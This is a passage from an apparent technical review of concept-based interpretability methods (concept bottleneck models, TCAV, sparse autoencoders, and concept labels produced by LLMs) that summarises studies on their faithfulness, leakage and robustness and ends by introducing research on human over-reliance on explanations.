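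The argument is much weaker for reasoning shortcuts. On the full parity task, several models predicted the labels almost perfectly for every combination of digits. An ordinary network that did the same would be a good parity classifier, whether or not any of its internal units distinguished a 3 from a 7. The concept-based model has a fault only because it also outputs a digit, such as a 3, as the basis for its label. In the driving example, an ordinary network might have a unit that responds to both pedestrians and red lights, but its output would not include a red light as the reason the car stopped.

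Marconato and colleagues add that people have a reason to take such names at face value, since the programmer of an ordinary logic program defines each symbol to match its name. In a neuro-symbolic model, the programmer still chooses the name, but training determines what the symbol responds to.

The evidence for reasoning shortcuts comes mainly from models trained without concept labels. A CBM trained on good annotations, such as those Koh and colleagues used, is much less likely to confuse one concept with another, although it can still learn the wrong rule. The risk is greatest for models whose developers chose the concept names but never checked them against labelled examples.

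## Concept vectors read from an already trained network

An ordinary image classifier has no concept layer, and rebuilding it as a CBM usually requires concept labels that the developer doesn't have. Concept activation vectors (CAVs) let an analyst study concepts in a trained network without changing it. The analyst defines each concept by choosing example images, so how well a vector matches its name depends on those examples and on the procedure that turns them into a direction.

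### From example pictures to a score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced CAVs together with a procedure called Testing with CAVs, or TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" predictions, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and 30 examples of a concept are sometimes enough.
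2. Run all the pictures through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. This is the CAV, v.
5. For each zebra photograph, measure how the zebra score changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of v.
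6. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises. This is the TCAV score.

Write a(x) for the activations that picture x produces at the chosen layer, and h for the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each activation, and multiplying it by v gives the slope in the direction of the CAV. If X is the set of zebra photographs, then

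TCAV = (number of x in X with S(x) > 0) / (number of x in X)

A score near 1 is supposed to mean that stripes raise the network's output for "zebra" in nearly every zebra photograph, and a score near 0 that they lower it in nearly every one. The formula counts only the sign of each slope, so a slope of 0.001 counts as much as a slope of 10.

The procedure produces a vector from any two sets of pictures, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat it with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a result only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras.

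### A layer with two activations

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Adding stripes to a picture raises the first by 1 and does not change the second, so the true direction of "striped" is (1, 0). Making a picture brighter raises both by the same amount. Four plain pictures, from dark to bright, have activations (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Four striped ones have (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3).

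The first activation can't separate the two groups, since a value of 2 could come from a striped picture or a brighter plain one. But the first activation minus the second is 1 for every striped picture and 0 for every plain one. A classifier that leaves the widest gap between the groups will use that difference, which makes the CAV (0.71, −0.71). The negative number only cancels out brightness and has nothing to do with stripes.

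The table applies this CAV to four zebra photographs with made-up gradients:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Slope along the CAV | Slope along the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | −0.7 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | −1.4 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 3) | −0.7 | 2 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 0.7 | 2 |

The TCAV score is 0.25, so the analyst concludes that stripes usually lower the "zebra" score. But adding stripes would raise the "zebra" score of all four photographs. Repeating the procedure wouldn't expose the mistake, because the classifier would correct for brightness every time and the result would pass the significance test.

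In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue that this problem arises because the classifier is trained to separate the groups rather than to find what the concept adds. They recommend subtracting the average activations for pictures without the concept from the average for pictures with it. In the example, this gives (2.5, 1.5) − (1.5, 1.5) = (1, 0), the true direction.

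They tested the remedy on concepts whose true direction they could measure. They put timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed the body parts of computer-generated birds, then compared each picture's activations with and without the change. The classifiers were better at telling the groups apart, but the difference of averages lay closer to the true direction at every layer they examined, so an accurate classifier can still provide a poor CAV.

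The remedy works only if brightness and other irrelevant properties are, on average, about the same in both groups. If the striped pictures in the example were also one step brighter on average, the difference of averages would be (2, 1), a mixture of stripes and brightness.

### A test with captions

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV in a case where they knew what each network relied on. They wrote captions inside pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on the pictures, varying how often the captions were wrong. They measured how well each network did on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly.

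For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, which one they relied on more depended on how reliable the captions had been. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. When 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

TCAV also helped explain an error in a network that graded diabetic eye disease. The network often graded mild cases as moderate. For the "mild" grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the network to give those aneurysms less weight.

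The caption test is good evidence that TCAV can work, but it was an easy case. A caption looks nothing like a cab, and the researchers could make separate examples of each, for instance by shuffling all the pixels outside the caption. Most concepts that matter to a doctor or a birder are harder to isolate.

### Opposite answers from different layers

An analyst has to choose which layer to read a concept vector from, and the choice can reverse the result. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested this on Elements, a set of artificial images whose objects vary in shape, colour and texture. One network had to recognise solid red squares. At one layer, the TCAV score for "cross" indicated that crosses made this class more likely, and at the next layer it indicated the reverse. The classifiers used to find the shape vectors were more than 93% accurate at every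 layer, so poor classifiers don't explain the contradiction.

The same thing happened in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Stripes appeared to make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely at a late layer but to have no effect at earlier ones.

The layers split evenly between a positive and a negative effect in only 5.5% of cases on Elements and 2.1% on ImageNet. But in 23% of cases on Elements and 14% on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers showed the opposite effect from the rest.

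Nicolson and colleagues also prove that two CAVs from different layers can have exactly the same effect only in a very special case, where the part of the network between the layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats at intervals of the first CAV. They suspect that each layer represents a different aspect of a concept, so that "striped" at an early layer and "striped" at a late one are not quite the same property. They advise analysts to compute CAVs at several layers. The conclusion is more secure if the scores agree, but the method provides no way to tell which layer's score to trust if they conflict.

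### Entangled concepts

Two CAVs are entangled when the vector for one concept also responds to the other. Kim and colleagues noticed that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. To compare two such concepts, they suggested training a classifier to separate them directly.

Nicolson and colleagues show how entanglement can produce a false explanation. They made a version of Elements in which only triangles could be red, though triangles could have other colours. TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", even though that class depends only on texture and shape. It did not do so when every combination of colour and shape was equally common.

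The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to have used redness. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because every red object in that dataset was a triangle. Redness was therefore valid evidence of the shape, and the network could have given it some weight without making any mistakes. Changing only the colour and checking whether the score changes would show whether it did.

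Mutually exclusive concepts can be entangled too. The vectors for different colours often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the "red" vector also meant "not blue" and "not green".

In a medical example from the same paper, the researchers trained a network to detect melanoma and computed CAVs for features that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The classifiers for these concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison set was random skin images, and 60–75% accurate when experts had labelled the comparison images as lacking the feature.

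The TCAV scores then looked sensible, with irregular features counting towards melanoma. They would probably have reassured a dermatologist who saw nothing else. But the vector for regular blood vessels was most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, even though the concepts are opposites. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both vectors had the same comparison images, and they conclude that nobody should interpret the scores.

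They recommend comparing the vectors with each other before using them. Vectors for opposite concepts should point in different directions, and vectors for unrelated concepts should not be similar. They also suggest checking whether a vector depends on where the concept appears in the picture, since examples with stripes only on the left produce a vector for "stripes on the left".

### Variation between random samples

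Each CAV depends on which random pictures the analyst draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the same network and concept can get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a CAV's variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random pictures.

Experiments on images, text, tables and combined image–text models broadly agree, but the variance can fall more slowly in practice. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted the curve 7.71/N + 0.10 to one layer of an image network, where N is the number of random pictures. On this curve, going from 10 to 100 pictures cuts the variance only to about a fifth. For vectors computed from the difference of averages, the curve was 7.24/N + 0.01, which cuts the variance to about a ninth.

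A more stable CAV often doesn't give a more stable TCAV score, because the score counts only the sign of each slope. Suppose that, of 100 zebra photographs, 30 have a clearly positive slope, 30 have a clearly negative one, and 40 have a slope of almost exactly zero. A tiny change in the CAV hardly changes the slopes, but it can flip the sign for many of those 40 at once, so the score can land anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

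Wenkmann and Garreau therefore give different advice for the vector and the TCAV score. Analysts who need a stable vector, for example to remove a concept from a network, should use the difference of averages and as many random pictures as possible. Those who need a stable TCAV score should divide the pictures among several runs and average the results, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. With 2,000 random pictures, 20 runs of 100 give a more stable score than a single run of 2,000. Averaging reduces only random variation, so an average over many runs can be very stable and still wrong, as in the brightness example.

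### The choice of probe dataset

The labelled pictures that define the concepts are called the probe dataset. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* compared explanations of one scene classifier using two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For 32 concepts that appear in both, the researchers computed one CAV from each dataset and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was below 0.1, with 0.27 for "ceiling" and a slightly negative value for "rock". The vectors still separated pictures with and without the concept well, with an average AUC of about 0.9.

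Other kinds of concept explanation changed just as much with the dataset. When the researchers named individual units of a network after the concepts that activate them most, 60 of 123 units got very different names from the two datasets. One unit was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. A simple regression explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one dataset, and by plaything and road with the other.

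The network was the same throughout, so these differences came from the probe data. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, although they admit that few large datasets have concept labels.

They also question whether networks could have built their predictions from the concepts in the explanations. If a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet or a shower, those objects should be easier to learn than "bathroom". To test this, they trained linear classifiers to predict concepts from the features of a standard image network. They scored them by average precision, adjusted for how rare each concept is:

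| Images | Median score, concepts | Median score, classes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five concepts that best explained it all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". The researchers advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes they explain.

However, the comparison favours the classes, because the researchers took the class scores from networks trained to recognise those classes, but the concept scores from only a linear classifier on fixed features. Koh and colleagues trained their CBMs directly on bird concepts, and those models predicted the concepts much better than one would expect from the 2.3%. A low score is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the network can't detect the concept.

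### Reading a concept from a layer and using it

As Koh and colleagues pointed out about their own probes, finding a concept in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. A network that tells horses from cows may represent the colour of the sky because it processes the whole picture.

TCAV is meant to close this gap by measuring whether the class score responds to the concept. This works only if the CAV contains the concept and nothing else. In the two-activation example, suppose the zebra score depended only on the second activation, so that its gradient was (0, 1) for every photograph. The classifier would still identify striped pictures perfectly, but stripes couldn't affect the score because they don't affect the second activation. The slope along the CAV would nevertheless be −0.71 for every photograph, giving a TCAV score of 0, the lowest possible. The analyst would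 wrongly report that stripes lower the zebra score in every photograph.

Even an exact concept direction shows only how the prediction responds to a very small change. If a photograph already has obvious stripes, making them slightly stronger may not change the zebra score, even though removing them would change the prediction.

Changing the picture is a more direct test. Kim and colleagues did this by removing the captions, and *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* suggests generating versions of a picture with and without a concept to see whether the prediction changes. The test works only if the edit changes nothing else in the picture. Post-hoc CBMs can build their concept layer from CAVs, so a vector that mixes stripes with brightness would also distort the concept scores these models display.

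### Features from sparse autoencoders

Instead of choosing concepts and looking for their directions, researchers can let an algorithm find directions and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations, a, from a few items in a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

a ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Training minimises ‖a − Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second keeps most of the strengths zⱼ at zero. Each direction with its strength is called a feature. Researchers use this method mostly on language models, where one layer can yield tens of thousands of features. To name a feature, they typically collect the text passages that activate it most and ask another language model to describe what those passages have in common. They then test whether a language model can use the description to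 predict which words activate the feature.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to trained language models and to copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions scored about equally well for both. The random copies had learned nothing about language, but their features were still easy to describe because they responded consistently to particular words. Features in the later layers of the trained models were less tied to single words, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

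Other comparisons found a clearer advantage for trained models. In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders for a trained model did significantly better than those for a randomly initialised one on most measures that use labelled concepts, but worse on one. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which description scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead, fixing some of its parts at random values or keeping them close to those values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used features to edit the model's knowledge, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. In one restricted version, however, training could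 still determine up to 36% of each direction's squared length, because the direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, to see how many an autoencoder would find. Four designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at a time, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three found almost none.

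## Concepts named and labelled by other AI models

Language models can name the features of a sparse autoencoder, and they can also write the whole concept list for a CBM. Another AI model can then label the images. Developers avoid the most expensive step in building a CBM, but they also lose the human labels they would need to check whether the concept scores match their names.

### From class names to concept scores

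A label-free CBM starts from an image network that is already trained and stays fixed. The developer then takes four steps:

1. Give a language model such as GPT-3 the names of the classes and ask for visual features that describe them.
2. Score every training image against every feature with a vision-language model such as CLIP. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the text fits the picture. A concept's score is the similarity between the embedding of the image and that of the concept's name.
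3. Train a linear layer to predict these scores from the fixed network's activations.
4. Train a second linear layer to predict the label from the predicted scores, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.

A post-hoc CBM can instead get its scores from concept activation vectors computed from a separate, labelled image collection such as Broden. If the fixed network is CLIP, the text embedding of a concept's name can serve as the vector. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a written description and draws a box around whatever matches it. VLG-CBM counts the concept as present if a box's confidence score is high enough.

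Using an AI model to label concepts saves a lot of money. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images for each concept, which cost $0.14 per concept, or about $370 for the 2,648 concepts they used on ImageNet.

Without human labels, however, developers can't measure concept accuracy, or leakage relative to the true concepts. They can only measure how well the concept layer reproduces another model's output. De Santis and colleagues point out that a close match shows the labels are consistent and learnable, but not that they are right. They found that the concepts proposed for a set of skin-lesion photographs included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". CLIP gives such phrases a score, just as it does for "irregular border".

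### Why label accuracy proves little

Write a for the fixed network's activations, a list of d numbers. If the concept layer multiplies them by a matrix W_c, and the label predictor multiplies the resulting scores by a matrix W_f, then

label scores = W_f ĉ = W_f (W_c a) = (W_f W_c) a = W a

The result is a single linear classifier on the activations, the same kind of model a developer would get by leaving out the concepts.

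Suppose there are only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the best linear score for "Black-billed Cuckoo" is 3a₁ + a₂. Someone names two concepts "magistrate" and "emperors", and their directions turn out to be a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. The label predictor can give "magistrate" a weight of 2 and "emperors" a weight of 1:

2(a₁ + a₂) + (a₁ − a₂) = 3a₁ + a₂

The model recognises cuckoos as well as any linear classifier could, and its explanation is about Roman law.

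The same method works for any W if the concept layer has d independent directions. The predictor only has to use W_f = W W_c⁺, where W_c⁺ is a matrix that undoes W_c. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that fewer directions can be enough. If the activations vary along only m independent directions, then m random concept directions almost certainly preserve all the information in them. If the activations lie on a curved surface of dimension m, the number of directions needed grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. The label predictor may then have to be more flexible than a weighted sum to recover the activations.

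In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call the collapse into one matrix the "linearity problem". They trained linear CBMs on ImageNet100, a set of photographs from 100 classes, using concept lists unrelated to the pictures. One list contained terms from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, and another contained 2,500 random strings of letters. Both models got more than 85% of the labels right. The random list had more entries than the 2,048 image-network activations it replaced.

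The algebra shows that label accuracy could be just as high if the concept layer didn't measure the concepts it names. It doesn't establish Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that such models bypass their concepts, because the label still depends on the concept scores and correcting a score still changes the prediction. If the concept layer measures black bills accurately, multiplying two matrices together on paper doesn't make it less accurate.

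### Random directions and random words

Models with random concepts can predict labels almost as accurately as models with named concepts, so label accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They replaced the concept layer with fixed random directions and trained only the label predictor. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of a network without a bottleneck. Models with concepts from Broden, GPT-3 or ConceptNet (a database of everyday knowledge) were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random directions. The results were similar on a bird dataset and two others.

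The researchers also trained a decoder to rebuild the network's activations from the random scores. Its error fell as the number of directions grew, which supports the explanation that the scores pass the activations on to the label predictor.

A label-free pipeline can also be run as usual with meaningless concept names. De Santis and colleagues did this for three models of CUB birds, replacing every concept with "bird" followed by a random dictionary word, such as "bird pizza". They included "bird" so that the annotating models would find at least some matches.

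Using only one or two of these phrases per prediction, VLG-CBM did almost as well as the original network, which identified 76.7% of the birds. This works because VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes in advance and looks for it only in pictures of those classes. If "bird pizza" is assigned to crows, the detector can mark it as present only in pictures of crows. A concept layer trained on those labels learns to recognise crows, whatever the concept is called.

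When the researchers used Grounding DINO to search every picture for every concept, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts. Real concepts now gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones, but only when the model used few concepts per prediction.

The third model was their own, M-CBM. A sparse autoencoder finds features in the fixed network, and GPT-4.1 names each one from ten pictures that activate it and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 then labels pictures for each name, and a new concept layer learns from these labels. The developers don't use the autoencoder's features directly because they regard a name as only a hypothesis about what a feature responds to.

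M-CBM did better with its real concept names than with random words when it used three to five concepts per prediction, but the difference largely disappeared with ten or more. Some of the advantage may not come from the names, because GPT-4.1 had a grid of example pictures when it labelled the real concepts but not when it labelled the random ones.

### Where the concept scores go wrong

Since label accuracy can't reveal bad concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues examine the concept layer directly. They call the layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts on the task's images with the lowest possible error. This definition is closer to concept accuracy than to the usual meaning of a faithful explanation, because it leaves out how the label predictor uses the concept scores. They identify two causes of failure.

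One is a difference between the images that taught the model a concept and the images it has to explain. A direction for "striped" learned from fabric samples may not fit striped birds. A result from the theory of domain adaptation limits the damage:

error on task images ≤ error on concept images + ½ d̂ + other terms

The other terms depend on the sample size and on whether any single layer could do well on both kinds of image. To estimate d̂, the researchers train a classifier to tell the two kinds of image apart from their activations. If it misclassifies a share ε of the images, then d̂ ≈ 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is never wrong. A d̂ of 2 adds 1 to the limit, which makes the limit useless because the error can't exceed 1.

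d̂ worked better for ranking image collections. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on artificial images and above 0.85 in a comparison of CUB with Broden. Developers can calculate d̂ without concept labels for the task images.

The other cause is systematic error in labels made by AI. If a linear concept layer fits such labels as well as possible, it is also the best layer for the true concepts only if, for every concept and every activation,

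average of (AI label − true label) × activation = 0

Suppose one activation is 1 in pictures of water and 0 elsewhere. Of 100 pictures of water, the labelling model wrongly labels 10 as containing a boat and makes no other mistakes. The errors add up to 10, so training raises the "boat" score whenever there is water. If the model had also missed 10 real boats, the errors would have cancelled out for this activation.

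Random mistakes do much less harm. If a quarter of all labels are flipped at random, pictures with a boat have the label "boat" 75% of the time and pictures without one 25% of the time. With enough pictures, a well-fitted score ends up near 0.75 or 0.25, which is less certain than it should be but still on the right side of 0.5. (The condition above doesn't strictly hold even here, because the direction of each error depends on the true label.)

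To test both causes, the researchers used the artificial Elements images of coloured, textured shapes. There are 36 classes, so guessing would be right about 3% of the time. They measured label accuracy twice, once with the label predictor the model had learned and once with the true rule that links concepts to classes:

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Labels, learned predictor | Labels, true rule |
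|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, similar images (all objects have the concept) | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, similar images (at least one object has it) | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
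| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures showed up in the learned predictor's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy could not have told a perfect concept layer from one that was nearly useless under the true rule.

Some of the other measures also conflict. Grounding DINO's concept layer was far more accurate than DINOv3's, but it identified almost none of the objects under the true rule. This is likely because Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, which lowers concept accuracy only slightly when most concepts are absent.

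Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose measuring how strongly the label errors correlate with the activations. The average correlation was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), so Grounding DINO's labels would rank best on this measure, although they did worst under the true rule. Comparing concept directions learned from noisy or AI-made labels with those learned from true labels was no more helpful. The similarity was only 0.02 for the layer trained on randomly flipped labels, even though that layer was 98% accurate.

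Elements is a hard test for models trained on photographs because its images show geometric shapes on a white background. But the three labelling models also made systematic errors on the 50 bird concepts that the researchers checked.

### Noisy labels on bird photographs

Random errors were far more harmful in another study. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped a share of the human concept labels in CUB at random and trained ordinary CBMs on the result:

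| Concept labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy, all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Most birds lack most attributes, so a model that marked every attribute absent would at least match the concept accuracy in the last row.

The damage was concentrated in about a quarter of the concepts. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell to 39.6% on these concepts but stayed at 98.6% on the others. The vulnerable concepts also mattered most, since they included all five of the concepts with the largest weights for 189 of the 200 species.

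The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained only a linear layer on a fixed network, which has little capacity to memorise wrong labels. Park and colleagues followed the set-up of Koh and colleagues, in which training also adjusts the image network. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, and many of its concepts are rare. If a concept is present in 10% of the pictures and a quarter of the labels are flipped, 7.5% of the pictures are correctly marked "present" and 22.5% are wrongly marked "present", so three out of four "present" labels are false. A model can still learn the concept, because pictures that have it are marked "present" more often than pictures that don't, but it needs many more examples.

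Park and colleagues reduced the damage with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions whose loss rises little when the network's weights change slightly. With 20% of the labels flipped, this method raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. Accuracy reached 85.1% when a simulated user corrected the ten least certain concepts in each picture. In practice, people would have to supply those corrections for every picture.

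The flipped labels and the remedies did not come from a study of AI annotation. Park and colleagues call for separate research on labels made by language models, whose errors may follow a pattern.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Researchers have also built CBMs from language models. Park and colleagues cite two examples with a similar two-stage design, *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2024) and *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). They expect their findings about noisy labels to apply to such models too, but they report experiments only on images.

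The linear derivation doesn't depend on images either. Suppose a language model uses one matrix to turn its internal activations into concept scores and another to turn those scores into a prediction. If the model has at least as many independent concept directions as activations, the two matrices can reproduce any linear output layer, whatever the concepts are called.

Concept names are harder to check in language models than in image models. Researchers can compare an image model's concept scores with the human labels in CUB, or test the model on artificial pictures whose properties are known. Park and colleagues note that researchers have not yet systematically built datasets with concept labels for language models. The random-word test doesn't require concept labels. Someone with access to the training procedure could replace the concept names with random words, retrain the model and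 measure how much accuracy it loses.

### Limiting the concepts per decision

Random directions can imitate a classifier only when there are many of them, so one defence is to limit each prediction to a few concepts. VLG-CBM measures this with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. With three classes, an NEC limit of five allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, which may be too few if members of a class look very different.

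De Santis and colleagues therefore count contributions to individual predictions. A concept's contribution is the size of its score times its weight. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is how many of the largest contributions it takes, on average, to reach 95% of the total. In one of their examples, a model recognises a Great Grey Shrike from these contributions:

- black mask across the eyes: 4.64
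- grey body with white underparts: 1.75
- white wingbars on grey wings: 1.60
- dark cap with pale cheek: 0.30
- light grey body and black wings: 0.23

If we ignore the tiny remainder, the total is 8.52 and 95% of it is 8.09. The three largest contributions add up to 7.99 and the four largest to 8.29, so this prediction counts as using four concepts.

The table shows label accuracy with an NCC of 5 and averaged over six limits from 5 to 30. In this comparison, VLG-CBM looks for every concept in every picture:

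| Model | CUB, NCC 5 | CUB, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| VLG-CBM | 69.1% | 72.3% | – | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

Without a bottleneck, the original networks reached 76.7% accuracy on CUB and 76.2% on ImageNet. Under the strictest limit, the label-free CBM lost 13 points on CUB, while M-CBM lost almost nothing. Much of the label-free CBM's accuracy had therefore come from many small contributions that no user would read.

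A limit on the number of concepts can block information spread over hundreds of scores, but not a single score that identifies the class. The original VLG-CBM would satisfy a limit of two concepts with "bird pizza" as its explanation. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that even their stricter models do much better than chance with random words, so the limit does not eliminate leakage.

### Non-linear encoders

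Tapli and colleagues propose a different remedy for the linearity problem, which is to put a non-linear step inside the concept encoder so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. (Their abstract places this step after the concept scores, but the method and experiments have it before them. The difference matters, because a non-linear label predictor would be even better at recovering the activations from meaningless scores.)

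On ImageNet100, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered the non-linear model's accuracy by about 25 points but did not affect the linear model's. The non-linear model still got roughly 60% of the labels right with random strings, compared with the 1% expected from guessing.

The argument also has a gap, because the encoder learns to reproduce the vision-language model's scores, which are a linear function of that model's image embedding. A perfect non-linear encoder would therefore still give the label predictor a linear function of an embedding, but one from a different network. The drop with random strings may partly reflect how hard it is to learn scores for meaningless text.

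Even with good concepts, the extra step lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 from 88.0% to 82.3%. A linear classifier without concepts reached 91.3%. Tapli and colleagues recovered some of the loss by training the label predictor to imitate that classifier, which raised accuracy to 85.6%. But because the imitated classifier uses no concepts, this training could also encourage leakage, and they say the models need further testing for it.

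### Better concepts and better annotation

Developers can also try to reject bad concept lists before training. Tapli and colleagues take the 100 highest concept scores for each picture, convert them to probabilities and calculate their entropy. Entropy is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum, 4.61, if all 100 are equal. With a vision-language model called SAIL, the entropy was 3.66 for concepts relevant to ImageNet100, 4.50 for Roman-law terms and 4.57 for random strings.

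The paper's results don't support its claim of a clear separation for every dataset and model. In four of the 12 combinations of dataset and vision-language model, Roman-law terms scored better than the relevant concepts. With CLIP, for example, they scored 4.42 on the bird photographs, slightly better than the 4.46 for actual bird attributes.

More evidence supports improving the labelling. De Santis and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's labels for 293 CUB attributes matched the human labels in 65.9% of cases. Showing GPT-4.1 example pictures of the attribute raised agreement to 69.5%, and having it label one picture at a time instead of 25 raised agreement to 74.0%. These figures are hard to interpret because the crowdworkers who supplied the human labels made mistakes, but the improvement suggests that the annotation method matters. Labelling one picture at a time would have raised the cost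 for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

They then replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model that produced vaguer and more repetitive names. On ImageNet, label accuracy with an NCC of 5 fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. On CUB it fell only from 73.7% to 71.4%, even though the concept layer's average AUC in predicting its own labels dropped from 90% to 74%. They suggest that leakage may have limited the drop in accuracy on CUB, where separating the classes may take less information.

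## Whether concept explanations make people trust a model too much

A few experiments have shown people concept explanations and recorded what they did. Such experiments are needed because measurements of models and simulated users can't establish whether real people are misled.

### Trust, reliance and agreement

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, separates the two because people's trust in a system doesn't always match how much they rely on it. A radiologist may distrust a system but follow it because she has to. She may also trust a system highly just because its answers usually match her own.

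People over-rely on a model when they accept its wrong advice, and under-rely when they reject its correct advice. Their reliance is appropriate when they can tell correct advice from wrong advice and follow only the correct advice.

Researchers often use agreement with a model as a proxy for trust, but people can agree with a model without trusting it. Suppose a birder and a model each sort photographs of sparrows into two species. Both are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 68% of the photographs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) even if the birder never sees the model's answers. If they tend to make mistakes on the same birds, they will agree even more often.

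One solution is to ask people for an answer before they see the model's advice and again afterwards, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. Researchers can then count how often people switched from a wrong answer to the model's correct one, and how often they kept a right answer when the model was wrong. Another solution is to compare people who get advice with people who work alone. This comparison matters a great deal for interpreting the main experiments on CBMs, because they asked for only one answer per case.

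### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Someone may feel sure she knows how a zip works until she has to explain it step by step.

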